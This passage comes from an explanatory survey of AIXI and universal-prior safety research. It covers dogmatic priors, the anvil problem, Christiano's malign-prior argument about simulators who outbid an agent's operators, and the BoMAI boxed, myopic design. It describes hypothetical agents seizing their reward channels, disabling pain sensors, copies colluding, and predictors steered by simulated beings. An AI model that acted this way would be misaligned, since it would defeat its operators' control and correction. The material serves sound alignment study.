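A passive predictor can recover from the same prior because its beliefs do not affect what it observes. Suppose it forecasts the rewards of a robot that someone else steers. The first time that person sends the robot to clean and a reward of 1 arrives, ν is ruled out. The predictor also corrects less extreme errors. Suppose a false hypothesis starts with odds of 1,000 to one over the true one, but gives each observed bit a probability of a half, while the true one gives it a probability of 1. The odds halve with every bit, so they are about even after ten bits and about 1,000 to one in favour of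 the true hypothesis after 20.

AIXI's forecasts for its own policy also converge. The robot in the dock predicts its 0.2 perfectly and is wrong only about actions it never takes.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

These priors can make AIXI perform worse than chance. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third bit right.

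In 2007, Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. If the machines differ, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. The measure's machine can also be chosen so that doing nothing gets almost the highest score.

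Pareto optimality, which Hutter had proved for AIXI, turned out to be trivial because every policy has it. For any two policies, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after one policy's action and 0 forever after the other's in the first situation where they act differently. So no policy can do better than another in one environment without doing worse in some other environment.

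Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, while it still relies heavily on its prior, and it may never gather the data that would correct the prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent, from 2013, explores more, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero whatever machine it uses. But it has to take actions that it knows will probably lose it a lot of reward or be dangerous. Its shortfall can also go to zero because it has fallen into a trap, where an agent can do as well as is still possible and receive almost no reward.

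### False beliefs about how rewards arise

In the discussion of *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), a commenter objected that AIXI assumes away a central problem of alignment, because the model lets designers give the agent any utility function they want. Cole Wyeth, a researcher who works on AIXI, replied that a version of the problem remains, because AIXI has to learn how its rewards arise. A false hypothesis about this can persist if AIXI gives it too much weight at the start and therefore avoids the actions that would refute it.

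For example, the cleaning robot might give a high weight to a program in which rewards depend on a clean floor, but the rewards stop forever if the brush ever stops turning. The robot would then brush all night and wear out the carpet. Every reward it received for a clean floor would fit this program as well as the true one. The robot would seem to its owners to value brushing for its own sake.

Wyeth compares this to goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. AIXI still maximises expected reward, so its goal has not changed, but its behaviour may look much like that of such a system. Its owners could not tell from watching it whether they needed to correct a goal or a belief.

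A false belief could also be useful. If π were the intended work and ν punished every departure from it, an agent with the prior in the table would value seizing its reward channel at no more than 0.09, and would leave the channel alone as long as it valued the intended work more. But the designers would first have to write π as a program that handles every situation correctly. If they could do that, they could run the program and would not need AIXI.

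### Is there a natural machine?

Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural and hope that their results will help researchers look for a natural one. One could require short translations between the chosen machine and an ordinary one, in both directions. By their bounds, this would not exclude much. Running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only 4 extra bits when ε is 0.1, and 10 when ε is 0.001. In the other direction, the translation must describe the ordinary machine, the policy π and ε, and a policy like "do nothing" has a very short description. Applying the requirement also means having an ordinary machine to start from. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid this by rating machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the long-run distribution he sought does not exist.

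Genewein and colleagues note that researchers often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit, because a fixed interpreter can translate between any two machines. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this depends on whether one fixes the machines or the data first. The average probabilities that two fixed machines give per symbol converge as the data grow, but for any fixed data, one can choose two machines whose probabilities differ by any factor.

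Suppose the data are 20 zeros and the only two candidate programs are "print zeros forever" and "print 20 zeros, then ones", which both fit the data perfectly. On a machine where the first program takes 5 bits and the second takes 15, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is a zero. If the lengths are swapped on another machine, those are the odds that the next bit is a one.

The appeal to the limit does not help anyone who uses a computable approximation, because two approximations may never converge. Sterkenburg cites Sven Neth's conclusion that defenders of Solomonoff induction cannot answer the objections about the choice of machine and about uncomputability at the same time.

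Sterkenburg also questions how much the preference for short programs contributes. The predictor converges because it gives some weight to every hypothesis, and many other weightings, including the dogmatic prior, would do this too.

The best defence is probably Solomonoff's own description of the theory, in 1997, as a "gold standard" for induction systems. A bounded version does approach the original as its limits on computation rise. Sterkenburg replies that any computable predictor counts as an approximation, given a suitable choice of machine and limits. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks designers would do better to examine the assumptions behind the learning methods they actually use.

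Including many hypotheses is still decent advice for a predictor, since a poor choice of machine causes only a finite number of errors. The advice is much less reliable for an agent that has to learn its goal from rewards, because the choice of machine can determine which actions the agent never tries.

### The anvil

The universal prior also leaves open how an agent should think about itself. AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses can contain it. The bounded version, AIXItl, is computable, but it is too big to be one of the programs it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention the common comparison of AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can change how the player thinks.

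A standard example is a robot running AIXI that drops an anvil on its head to see what happens. *The Problem with AIXI* discusses this in a dialogue between Rob, who represents the author and Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. The robot can learn a lot about its hardware, and may even predict what a sensor pointed at its memory chips will show after the blow. But when it calculates the value of dropping the anvil, it assumes it will still remember everything afterwards and choose the best actions. The AIXI equation contains this assumption because it maximises over every future action.

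The robot therefore seems to have as little to lose from the experiment as from testing for a delusion box. If the blow brings no reward, a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 per step expects to lose that amount once and go back to work, so even a small chance of a much higher reward makes the blow worth trying.

Xia proposes adding programs that stop, or that print a special symbol for death. Rob replies that such a program needs an extra rule, which nothing in the robot's experience supports because the robot has never died. If the rule takes 30 bits, the program starts with about a billionth of the weight of the same program without it. Xia points out that a good predictor that sees 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will expect 2, then 0, and perhaps zeros after that. Rob accepts this but doubts that a robot's complicated experiences before the blow would resemble a countdown.

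Rob's argument is weaker if the robot has learned some physics. A program that simulates the room and prints the signal in the robot's camera cable needs no separate rule for death, because it will print a blank signal once the anvil has crushed the cable.

### Linking a world to a stream of percepts

Such a program has to do two things. It simulates a physical world, and it applies a readout rule that turns some part of that world into percepts. Several readout rules can fit the same history:

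| Readout rule for the reward | Predicted reward after the blow |
|---|---|
| Print the signal in the reward cable, or 0 if there is none | 0 forever |
| Print the signal in the reward cable, or repeat the last one if there is none | 0.6 forever |
| Print the signal in the nearest working reward cable | Whatever another robot earns |

All three rules use the same physics, so better physics cannot settle which one is right. Their weights depend on their lengths, and therefore on the reference machine. The robot will avoid the anvil if the first rule has most of the weight, but otherwise it may not. The cleaning robot faced a similar ambiguity about whether its reward came from the floor or from the supervisor's typing.

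Rob wants agents to have explicit "bridge hypotheses", which link their own computations and experiences to physical processes in the world. AIXI instead has one fixed rule, that its percepts are whatever the program prints. An agent with bridge hypotheses could see an anvil crush another robot's computer and conclude that an anvil would stop its own thinking too. It would look for a simple world with a simple link to its experiences, whereas AIXI looks for the shortest program that prints its percepts. Xia objects that nobody has shown mathematically that this would work better, and Rob concedes this.

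### Teaching caution with pain

Xia also suggests that AIXI doesn't need to understand death if its rewards teach it to avoid danger. The trainers could lower its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. They could also let it learn how damage affects its actions by making small, reversible changes to its hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse to slow its right arm.

Human experience gives this reply some support. People learn to avoid injury long before they know anything about the brain, and people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly.

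Rob gives three reasons why it may not be enough:

- The robot learns what its trainers consider dangerous. If it expects them to overlook an unusual threat, it expects no punishment and has no reason to be careful.
- Small punishments do not teach it to fear a permanent loss. Suppose it has 100 steps left at 0.6 each and thinks there might be a reward of 1 per step at the bottom of a cliff. Jumping could gain it 40, so a punishment of 5 deters it only if it thinks the chance is below one in eight.
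- The robot may notice that punishments come from a person's hand on a button, and test whether they stop when the person is gone.

A pain sensor built into the robot's body would not depend on anyone's attention, but the robot could try to disable it, like any other part of the reward channel. Pain signals seem most useful for dangers that come in mild forms first, and are of little help with a new danger that is fatal the first time.

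Xia proposes starting the robot in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. This training would give the robot a dogmatic prior. Rob points out that if the robot can safely test this belief, it will learn that the belief is false. If it is too afraid to test it, the fear may spread to other actions, including useful ones.

### Agents that model themselves

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own world is to apply the universal prior to actions and percepts together, so that the same programs must predict both. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They analyzed its beliefs mathematically in a very simple environment, where each action is a single bit and the reward equals that bit. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain that the next reward will match its action, whereas ordinary AIXI does.

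The proof lets an adversary choose the sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the prior so that its probabilities add up to one also solves the problem in deterministic environments.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had found another approach in 2015. They allowed AIXI's hypotheses to consult a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. This makes the hypotheses as hard to compute as the agent, so they can include the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate the agent's behaviour ever more closely. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own hardware.

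*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces environments with "universes", which describe the agent and its surroundings together, including how the agent learns. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and must learn from experience what kind of agent it is.

An agent's predictions converge only if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition called the grain of truth. This is hard to arrange. Suppose the designers add the agent's current policy to the hypotheses of a second agent that interacts with it. This changes the second agent's forecasts and therefore its best policy. The designers then have to add that new policy to the first agent's hypotheses, which changes the first agent's policy, and so on.

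Meulemans and colleagues resolve the circularity with a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that one exists.

The universal prior then favours universes that contain similar agents. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000, but two copies take little more than 1,000. An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it plays a game with an exact copy of itself, in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent defects, because defecting earns more points whatever the copy does. An agent that expects the copy to choose as it does cooperates, because it expects 3 points from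 cooperating and 1 from defecting. People may welcome such cooperation in a negotiation, but it could also help copies of an AI seize their reward channels together.

An agent of this kind can at least represent a universe in which an anvil ends its ability to act. But it may give that universe too little weight because, as with AIXI, convergence does not guarantee correct beliefs about actions the agent hasn't tried. The reward is also still part of the percept, and an agent that understands its own hardware is better able to find the sensor that delivers the reward.

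## From 2016: simulations inside the universal prior and the rewards they offer

Some programs in the universal prior simulate universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in some of those universes. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that such beings would have a reason to influence anyone who makes decisions with the prior, and that the programs containing them might have much of the prior's weight when a decision matters. A prior is malign if agents inside its hypotheses partly control its predictions to influence its user. AIXI predicts its own rewards, so these agents could compete with its operators by offering it larger rewards.

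### Earlier versions of the worry

Christiano warned in 2011 that an agent with greater resources could simulate the person whose recordings define an AI's goal. In a 2012 comment, he raised a similar problem about the AI's own beliefs. He wrote that an AI with a universal prior over environments in effect believes it is in a simulation, and that the simulator might have "perverse motives". The AI should then draw very different conclusions from what it observes. He expected a well-formulated decision theory to avoid the problem.

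In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discusses how operators could control an AI by promising it rewards. In a special case that he calls anthropic capture, the AI thinks it may be in a simulation, so it has a reason to behave well in case the simulators are testing it and will reward it. Nobody has to run the simulation for this to work, because the AI only has to think it may be in one.

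Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in an Arbital page on distant superintelligences that an alien superintelligence could simulate so many copies of an AI that the AI's most probable environment would be one the aliens control. The aliens could then make the AI's rewards depend on doing what they want. Yudkowsky advised designers to keep an AI from modelling distant superintelligences at all unless they are extremely confident that it is safe.

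### How simulated beings could control a prediction

Christiano's argument starts from the fact that a very short program can specify a universe. The rules of the Game of Life fit into a few bytes, and he expected that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could produce universes hospitable to life. The program only has to specify the laws and a starting state. If it runs for long enough, life may evolve, spread and come to control most of the simulated universe, even though the program contains no description of life.

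Some of these beings work out the laws of their universe and notice that it has a short description, so it must have significant weight in some versions of the universal prior. They search other possible universes for someone who uses such a prior to make an important decision, because by controlling the prediction they could control the decision. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which explains the argument in detail, gives the extreme example of a user who asks which computer program to write and run next. The beings could answer with a program that brings them into existence in the user's world.

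The beings also need a way to influence the output. A program that simulates a universe uses a readout rule, like those in the anvil example, to turn some part of that universe into output. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there is not. People could control its output by moving iron. That rule is too complicated to have much weight, so the beings would look for the simplest rules and arrange matter in the places those rules read from.

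They use this channel to send the data the user has already seen, such as a camera's record up to the present, which they know from simulating the user. Their program then fits the history as well as the true program does. They keep predicting correctly until an important decision comes up, and then send whatever will make the user decide as they wish.

A short program for a camera's record might save bits by taking a detour through another universe. Xu compares this to writing in an invented version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and call the command that executes quoted text.

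The beings' program can predict accurately for a while and then deceive without being any longer. One objection is that the switch needs an extra instruction, but it follows from the beings' plans, which follow from the laws and the starting state. The bound on total error doesn't prevent the deception either, because the beings can save their few errors for the decisions that matter.

### Counting bits

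The outcome depends on which programs are shorter. If the simulators' program is 20 bits shorter than a direct description of the camera's record, it starts with 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight. Both programs predict the same data until the decision, so the ratio of their weights stays the same, and the simulators then control almost all of the forecast.

A direct program simulates our universe and specifies where to find the camera. Christiano pointed out that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler to locate. The simulators consider only important places, so they have fewer to choose from. This saving is part of what he called the anthropic update: the simulators can take into account that someone is using a particular prior to make an important decision, whereas the direct program is no shorter because of it.

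As an example, he supposed that one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing. Choosing only among those saves log₂(10¹⁵), or about 50 bits. In return, the program has to specify the simulators' universe and its channel, and it loses weight if few such civilisations bother to interfere. Christiano thought the simulators might plausibly start with more than a billionth of the prior's weight, which corresponds to a cost of at most 30 bits. Putting these two guesses together gives them a 20-bit advantage:

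| Difference from the direct program | Bits |
|---|---|
| Universe, channel and willingness to interfere (a billionth of the weight) | +30 |
| Choosing only among important strings (one in a quadrillion) | −50 |
| Total | −20, or a factor of about a million |

Adding up Xu's figures this way gives a different answer. A universe based on the Game of Life might take 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the readout rule, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The beings can ignore users whose reference machine gives their universe little weight, which might leave one universe in a million to one in a billion and save 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, they save another 10 bits. With only these savings, their program is still about 90 bits too long.

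Xu compares the 16 bytes with a megabyte and concludes from this that the simulators do well. The megabyte is his estimate of the information in the observations of someone making an important decision with a particular version of the prior. But the simulators save only the part of this information that follows from the decision's importance and its use of the prior. They still have to pick out this decision from all similar ones, as the direct program does.

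Charlie Steiner expected the prior to be harmless until he made his own estimates. He put the description of our universe at a few hundred bits and that of a simple computer at a few thousand. Most of the direct program's length went into picking out one observer from all the similar ones with different memories. He thought this might take 10⁸ bits, counting the branches of a quantum universe. The simulators save nearly all of those bits and win easily if only one observer in the universe ever uses the prior, but they save nothing and probably lose if every similar observer uses it. By this estimate, the user most at risk is the first person to make a crucial decision with the prior.

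These estimates range from a disadvantage of about 90 bits to an advantage of 100 million. They support the claim that the simulators could dominate the prior but are much too uncertain to show that they would.

Wei Dai suggested another source of weight. Suppose aliens live in a universe with the same laws as ours but a different starting state, and build a trillion physical copies of our planet. The program for the real planet consists of the laws, our universe's starting state and directions to the planet. The program for a copy differs only in using the aliens' starting state and directions to the copy. It doesn't have to describe the alien civilisation, which arises from the laws and the starting state, so each copy could have about as much weight as the original. Together the copies would have a trillion times as much, an advantage of about 40 bits.

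If the aliens interfered with a copy and the real planet then observed nothing unusual, that copy would lose its weight. Dai proposed that they could stop that copy and use its computers to start a new one from a copy they hadn't interfered with. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, replies that the user should eventually learn to stop expecting interference. Moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so specifying when the aliens will interfere takes more and more bits. But the number of bits grows very slowly, and fear of interference could affect decisions for many years.

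### Outbidding the operators

Simulators who want to influence AIXI can offer it a reward directly. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input, so beings inside a program can observe each action and set the next reward based on it.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent can choose action A or B. It assigns a probability of 99% to the ordinary world, where its operators give a reward of 5 for A and nothing for B. It assigns 1% to a simulation whose creators give 1,000 for B and nothing for A. The expected reward is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 for A and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for B, so the agent chooses B. It would choose B whenever the simulation's probability was above about 0.5%.

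If the agent is in the ordinary world, it receives no reward for B. This refutes the simulation hypothesis, but only after the agent has acted. The simulators never reward the real agent, and rewarding a simulated one only requires them to output a number.

An upper limit on rewards weakens the simulators' offer. If no reward can exceed 10, the offer is worth at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. More generally, if the maximum is 1 and the operators give r for A, the simulators succeed only if their probability is above r/(1 + r). This is 37.5% when r is 0.6 and 50% when r is 1. A limit protects against unlikely simulators who promise huge rewards, but not against simulators with most of the prior's weight. It also gives little protection when the operators reward the two actions almost equally. If they give 1 for A and 0.999 for B, simulators who offer 1 for B succeed even if their probability is only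 0.1%.

Besides, limiting each reward does not limit the total. Suppose the operators give a reward of 1 per step for five steps and then switch the agent off, while the simulators promise 1 per step for 1,000 steps. An agent that adds up all its rewards faces the original choice between 4.95 and 10. An agent that looks only five steps ahead values the simulators' offer at 0.05 and chooses A.

Discounting works the same way. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the simulators' offer is worth about 1.0 and the operators' about 4.9, so the agent chooses A. With a factor of 0.999, the simulators' offer is worth 6.3, which is more than the operators', so the agent chooses it instead. As with the delusion box, designers who make an agent ignore distant rewards must accept that it will neglect slow tasks.

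Other simulators may want the opposite. If simulators with a probability of 0.6% offer 1,000 for B and others with 0.4% offer 1,000 for A, then A is worth 4.95 + 4 = 8.95 and B is worth 6. Some critics expect offers to cancel out like this, in which case the simulators would foresee it and make no offers.

Xu gives two reasons why the influences of rival civilisations might not cancel out. Weight falls exponentially with program length, so one very simple universe could outweigh all its rivals, and civilisations with different values may care about different decisions. Even 100 equally strong rivals could share their influence if each interfered with a probability of 1%, which would reduce each one's weight by only about 7 bits. Christiano expected such civilisations to bargain early in their history to avoid wasting resources on competition.

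### Whether the beings can find the channel

One critic objected that beings inside a program cannot know which part of their universe determines its output. For example, a Turing machine might store the universe on two work tapes and write predictions on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants have no evidence about the output. If the machine has ten internal states, two work tapes and one input tape, its table of instructions has 80 entries. Each entry can print a 0, a 1 or nothing, which allows 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, different output rules. For every rule that prints a 1 somewhere, an equally simple rule prints a 0 there. Building a conspicuous beacon is therefore no more likely to produce the desired output than anything else the inhabitants might do.

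The critic thought the simulated beings could infer only that, if someone is still running them to make predictions, their output must have matched the data so far, so their best chance of remaining useful is to carry on as before. A deliberate deviation would probably end the simulation.

Christiano replied that none of these 10³⁸ rules reads a camera either. In a universe based on the Game of Life, a camera's record might be the magnetisation of a piece of hard drive hurtling through space, so a rule that reads it needs many extra states in the machine. The simulators therefore don't have to find the true output rule. They only have to match a larger share of the possible rules than a camera whose builders gave no thought to output rules. They could write their message with clumps of matter the size of stars, in particle collisions of unprecedented energy, on a quadrillion cameras, or in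 all these ways at once.

This reply answers most of the objection because it compares the two programs directly instead of estimating the simulators' absolute chance of success. The critic still held that beings who know nothing about the output rule can only guess, and that sensible beings would not devote many resources to such a guess. Christiano conceded that an early camera has some advantages, since it exists sooner and in a world with fewer other conspicuous things to read, but he considered them small.

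A simple rule starts reading at the beginning of the universe, long before anyone can control the output. Specifying a later start takes extra bits, but a rule for reading a camera also has to skip billions of years, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A rule could also wait for a particular sequence that would never occur naturally, which would give the inhabitants as long as they liked to think. Still, according to Wyeth, the AI researcher Abram Demski suspects that pointing to a very late time may take the simulators too many bits.

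The same critic proposed a harmless competitor to the simulators. A program could make the anthropic update itself, by sampling from the prior and keeping only data that someone would use for an important decision. It would save as many bits as the simulators without being meant to deceive anyone. Christiano answered that describing the prior within its own programming language takes far more bits than describing a simple universe. The critic thought evolving life in such a language would be just as cumbersome, and neither had a calculation to settle the question.

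### Simulating a user of an uncomputable prior

In a question listed in LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, the blogger nostalgebraist found a gap in the step where the beings search for users. The universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can use it exactly, and beings inside a program cannot simulate an uncomputable universe where someone does. They could look for users of a computable approximation, but anyone who needs answers in reasonable time would choose one that penalises slow programs. Such an approximation would give very little weight to a program that has to run a universe for billions of years before it prints anything.

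The beings also face a problem of self-reference. They can influence a user only if the user's predictor runs their program. To simulate the user, they must therefore simulate the predictor, which simulates them and all the irrelevant galaxies in their universe. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, so their simulation reaches the moment when the user reads their message long after they had to write it.

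One reply was that people often influence procedures they could not carry out. An expert who is one of a government's ten advisers can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government or the other advisers. Likewise, the beings might predict a user's decision by reasoning instead of by exact simulation.

Steiner gave a more technical answer, using the example of a universe that is computable except for one device that gives the universal prior's forecasts. The beings can simulate this universe up to the moment when someone first consults the device, which is enough to influence the first answer. If they control the answers, they also know what the device will print and can continue the simulation. Otherwise, they can guess each bit, which adds one bit of program length per guess. The direct program would need the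 same extra length, because those answers look random to any program.

nostalgebraist replied that small errors may matter a great deal when a system contains a copy of itself, because a slight change in the approximation could remove the simulators' influence entirely. Nobody has shown that the power needed to steer such a prior is less than the power needed to use it. Of all the steps in Christiano's argument, this one has the least support, and the bit counts assume that it works.

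The beings would also have to consider the search worth the computing power, which they could use for things they value more. Xu answers that they can do most of the work once and use it for many universes, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. Christiano conceded that a very exact simulation of history could take a lot of computation. If the direct program predicts much better because it gets every historical detail right, the prior might become harmless after enough real data. But an agent that only reasons about the prior could not check those details, so it might still expect simulators to control it.

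### Correct beliefs and mistaken ones

If a civilisation really has created a trillion copies of an agent's situation, an agent in that situation is right to think it is probably one of the copies. Wyeth once rejected the malign prior argument for this reason. If the universal prior gives simulations the correct weight, then people should give them the same weight, and nobody has manipulated anything.

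Conversations at a conference, particularly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, led Wyeth to partly change position in April 2025. The universal prior does not include the assumption that it is running on a computer. Under this prior, its observations could just as well come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, an example Wyeth credits to Vanessa Kosoy. The direct program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the observations come from a sensor attached to something that makes predictions. The simulators copy only decision-makers, so their program needs almost no extra bits to specify this. People already know that anything making predictions about the universe must be part of it, and would not count that fact as evidence for simulators.

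Wyeth compares the mistake to arguing for God from the surprising fact that one is a thinking being and not a rock. The prior assigns a low probability to something that should be a given, and this gives the simulators extra weight. This part of the argument concerns a defect in the prior, whereas the trillion copies could mislead any good reasoner.

Fixing this defect does not make the predictor safe. Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) considers a "naturalized" predictor, which models itself as a physical predictor somewhere in the universe and makes the anthropic update itself. Suppose people use it to forecast what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Aliens in the same universe could build many such predictors, feed each one the same data that the humans' predictor has received, and follow the data with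 a manipulative message. Most predictors that had received those data would then belong to the aliens, so the humans' predictor would rightly predict the manipulative message.

Instead of running computer simulations, the aliens could use some of the universe's many galaxies for "zoo" planets that resemble the Earth, with nanobots that influence what the person in the room writes. A test for whether an environment is physically real would not help the predictor, because the zoos are real.

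Taylor also considered giving more weight to predictors whose users affect more of the universe, since a zoo planet usually affects very little. But this requires knowing which parts of the universe are important before the predictor has learned anything. If the measure of importance contained an error, aliens could exploit it by giving their zoos a region that it wrongly rated as valuable. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about getting the measure right.

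### The argument without the universal prior

David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes the argument without the Solomonoff prior. In its example, humanity must either go to war with some aliens or give in to their demands, and it asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether its president will approve of each choice ten years later. The oracle reasons that such moments are rare in reality but take few resources to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that most civilisations likely to run such simulations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. They would show it an approving president if it recommended giving in and a disapproving one if it recommended war, so it recommends giving in.

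Suppose there are 999 simulated oracles for every real one, and that in reality the president would approve of war with a probability of 90% and of giving in with a probability of 10%. An oracle that does not know which one it is gives these forecasts:

| Recommendation | Approval in reality | Approval in the simulations | Oracle's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 90% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Giving in | 10% | 100% | 99.91% |

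These forecasts are right for an average oracle but useless to the people who asked for them. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for a probability when the stakes differ so much. The decision determines the future of whole regions of space if it is made in the real world, but affects almost nothing in a short simulation. Anyone who weights each case by how much the decision affects will choose war, even if they agree that they are probably in a simulation. Matolcsi applies the same rule to everyday decisions, acting as if in the real world while giving a high probability to being in a simulation.

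The oracle may also disagree with people about how likely a simulation is. A simulation that contains only the oracle takes the least computation to run, so the oracle may conclude that it exists alone. In Matolcsi's story, the aliens have taken a farmer's land. The farmer objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle accepts that the farmer would have a good argument if the farmer existed.

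Christiano's version gives the simulators a large weight because their universe has a short description, while Matolcsi's does so because they run many simulations. Matolcsi considers the two arguments otherwise equivalent, and thinks that questions about Turing machines and output channels have distracted people from the main point. Matolcsi's version drops several of the parts that critics attacked, but it also loses Wyeth's explanation of why the universal prior in particular might assign simulators a high probability without good reason.

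AIXI cannot follow Matolcsi's advice. It maximises the reward in its percepts, and a reward of 1 counts the same in a simulation that takes little compute as it does in reality. An agent with a utility function over states of the world could treat the two differently, since it might value a clean floor in a short simulation much less than a real one.

This helps only if the agent already has the right utility function. If it still has to learn what people value by watching them, simulators could fill their simulation with beings who behave like humans up to a certain date and then reveal other values. If the agent gives such simulations enough weight, it may conclude that the people around it have those values too. A proposal like Christiano's, which defines a person by a short program, gives simulators a similar opportunity.

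One suggestion is that the agent, while it learns, should ignore all hypotheses in which it is in a simulation. But this requires a formal definition of which programs count as simulations, and nobody knows how to write one. A commenter on Taylor's post proposed letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code using few bits, so that a direct program could locate the agent in as few bits as the simulators need. The agent would also give little weight to times at which its hypotheses disagree about how its teacher will behave. It might then learn at least the teacher's short-term goals, which the simulators had no chance to distort.

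### Refusing the offers

Simulators have a reason to run simulations only if doing so changes what the real agent does. If the agent had a policy of refusing all such offers and threats, the simulations would be pointless, and sufficiently insightful simulators would not run them. Several participants in the debate therefore think the problem lies in the agent's decision theory, not its prior.

In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter objected that a malign hypothesis looks to the agent like any other belief about the world, such as that nearly every available action will lead to disaster, and not like an offer from outside. An agent needs beliefs to choose its actions, and it cannot ignore some of them on the grounds that they are manipulative, since that is also a belief. The defender of the policy replied that the agent should ask how likely the simulation would be if the agent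 never took simulators into account. It would be very unlikely, because nobody would have built it. Both agreed that there is no formal theory yet of how an agent should carry out this reasoning.

AIXI, at least, could not adopt the policy. It treats each environment program as fixed and evaluates actions only by the reward they bring in it, so it never accounts for the possibility that the simulation exists because of how AIXI makes decisions.

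### Weight in practice

Wyeth lists many conditions that the simulators must meet. Their universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and contain a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with others attempting the same thing. The user's universe must be computable, and the user must be able to reason about the simulators. Wyeth does not think the argument is obviously flawed, but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. Matolcsi also doubts that any of this will matter in the near future.

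Steiner accepted that the prior is malign but considered this mostly a curiosity, because nobody has a device that computes the prior. Approximations such as AIXItl or neural networks cannot run another universe for billions of years, so no one inside such a universe can send them messages. The approximations might work out what simulators would want by abstract reasoning, but Steiner thought this would be very hard without running the simulation, since beings from a simple universe need not have simple desires.

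Another participant thought this underestimates abstract reasoning. Any capable AI has to predict a world too large for it to simulate, so it already relies on general arguments about what is likely. If it found a convincing argument that a powerful civilisation had reason to simulate it, it could assign a high probability to being in such a simulation without running the simulation itself. For the same reason, Taylor doubts that a speed prior would remove the problem, since a program that reasons about simulators in the abstract can be both short and fast.

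## 2019: sealed episodes and priors that charge for computation

An agent that looks only a few steps ahead ignores a delusion box that takes too long to set up, and it turns down simulators who promise rewards in the distant future. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) combined this short-sightedness with a locked room. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), was meant to learn any task its operators rewarded without seeking power over the outside world.

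BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It acts in episodes of m steps each and maximises only the total reward of the current episode. The operator can leave by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens and makes the reward 0 for every remaining step.

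Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and BoMAI earns a reward of 0.6 per step for useful answers about cancer research. At step 20 it could persuade the operator to go out and build a machine that takes over the keyboard. That machine might deliver the maximum reward in every later episode, but BoMAI doesn't count later episodes. The operator's departure would end the current episode with a total reward of 12 instead of 60, so BoMAI keeps answering questions.

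The argument holds only if no information leaves the room while the door is closed. The designers sketch a glass box for the operator inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and a rise in pressure in either vacuum erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. The designers also consider signaling by blocking neutrinos, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

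### Learning from a mentor

Like AIXI, BoMAI weighs models of its environment. In the version published in 2020, each model is a Turing machine with at most ℓ cells of working memory. The model's prior weight is β^ℓ times a factor that depends on the machine, where the designers choose β between 0 and 1. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable model and plans the whole episode with it, rather than averaging over all its hypotheses as AIXI does.

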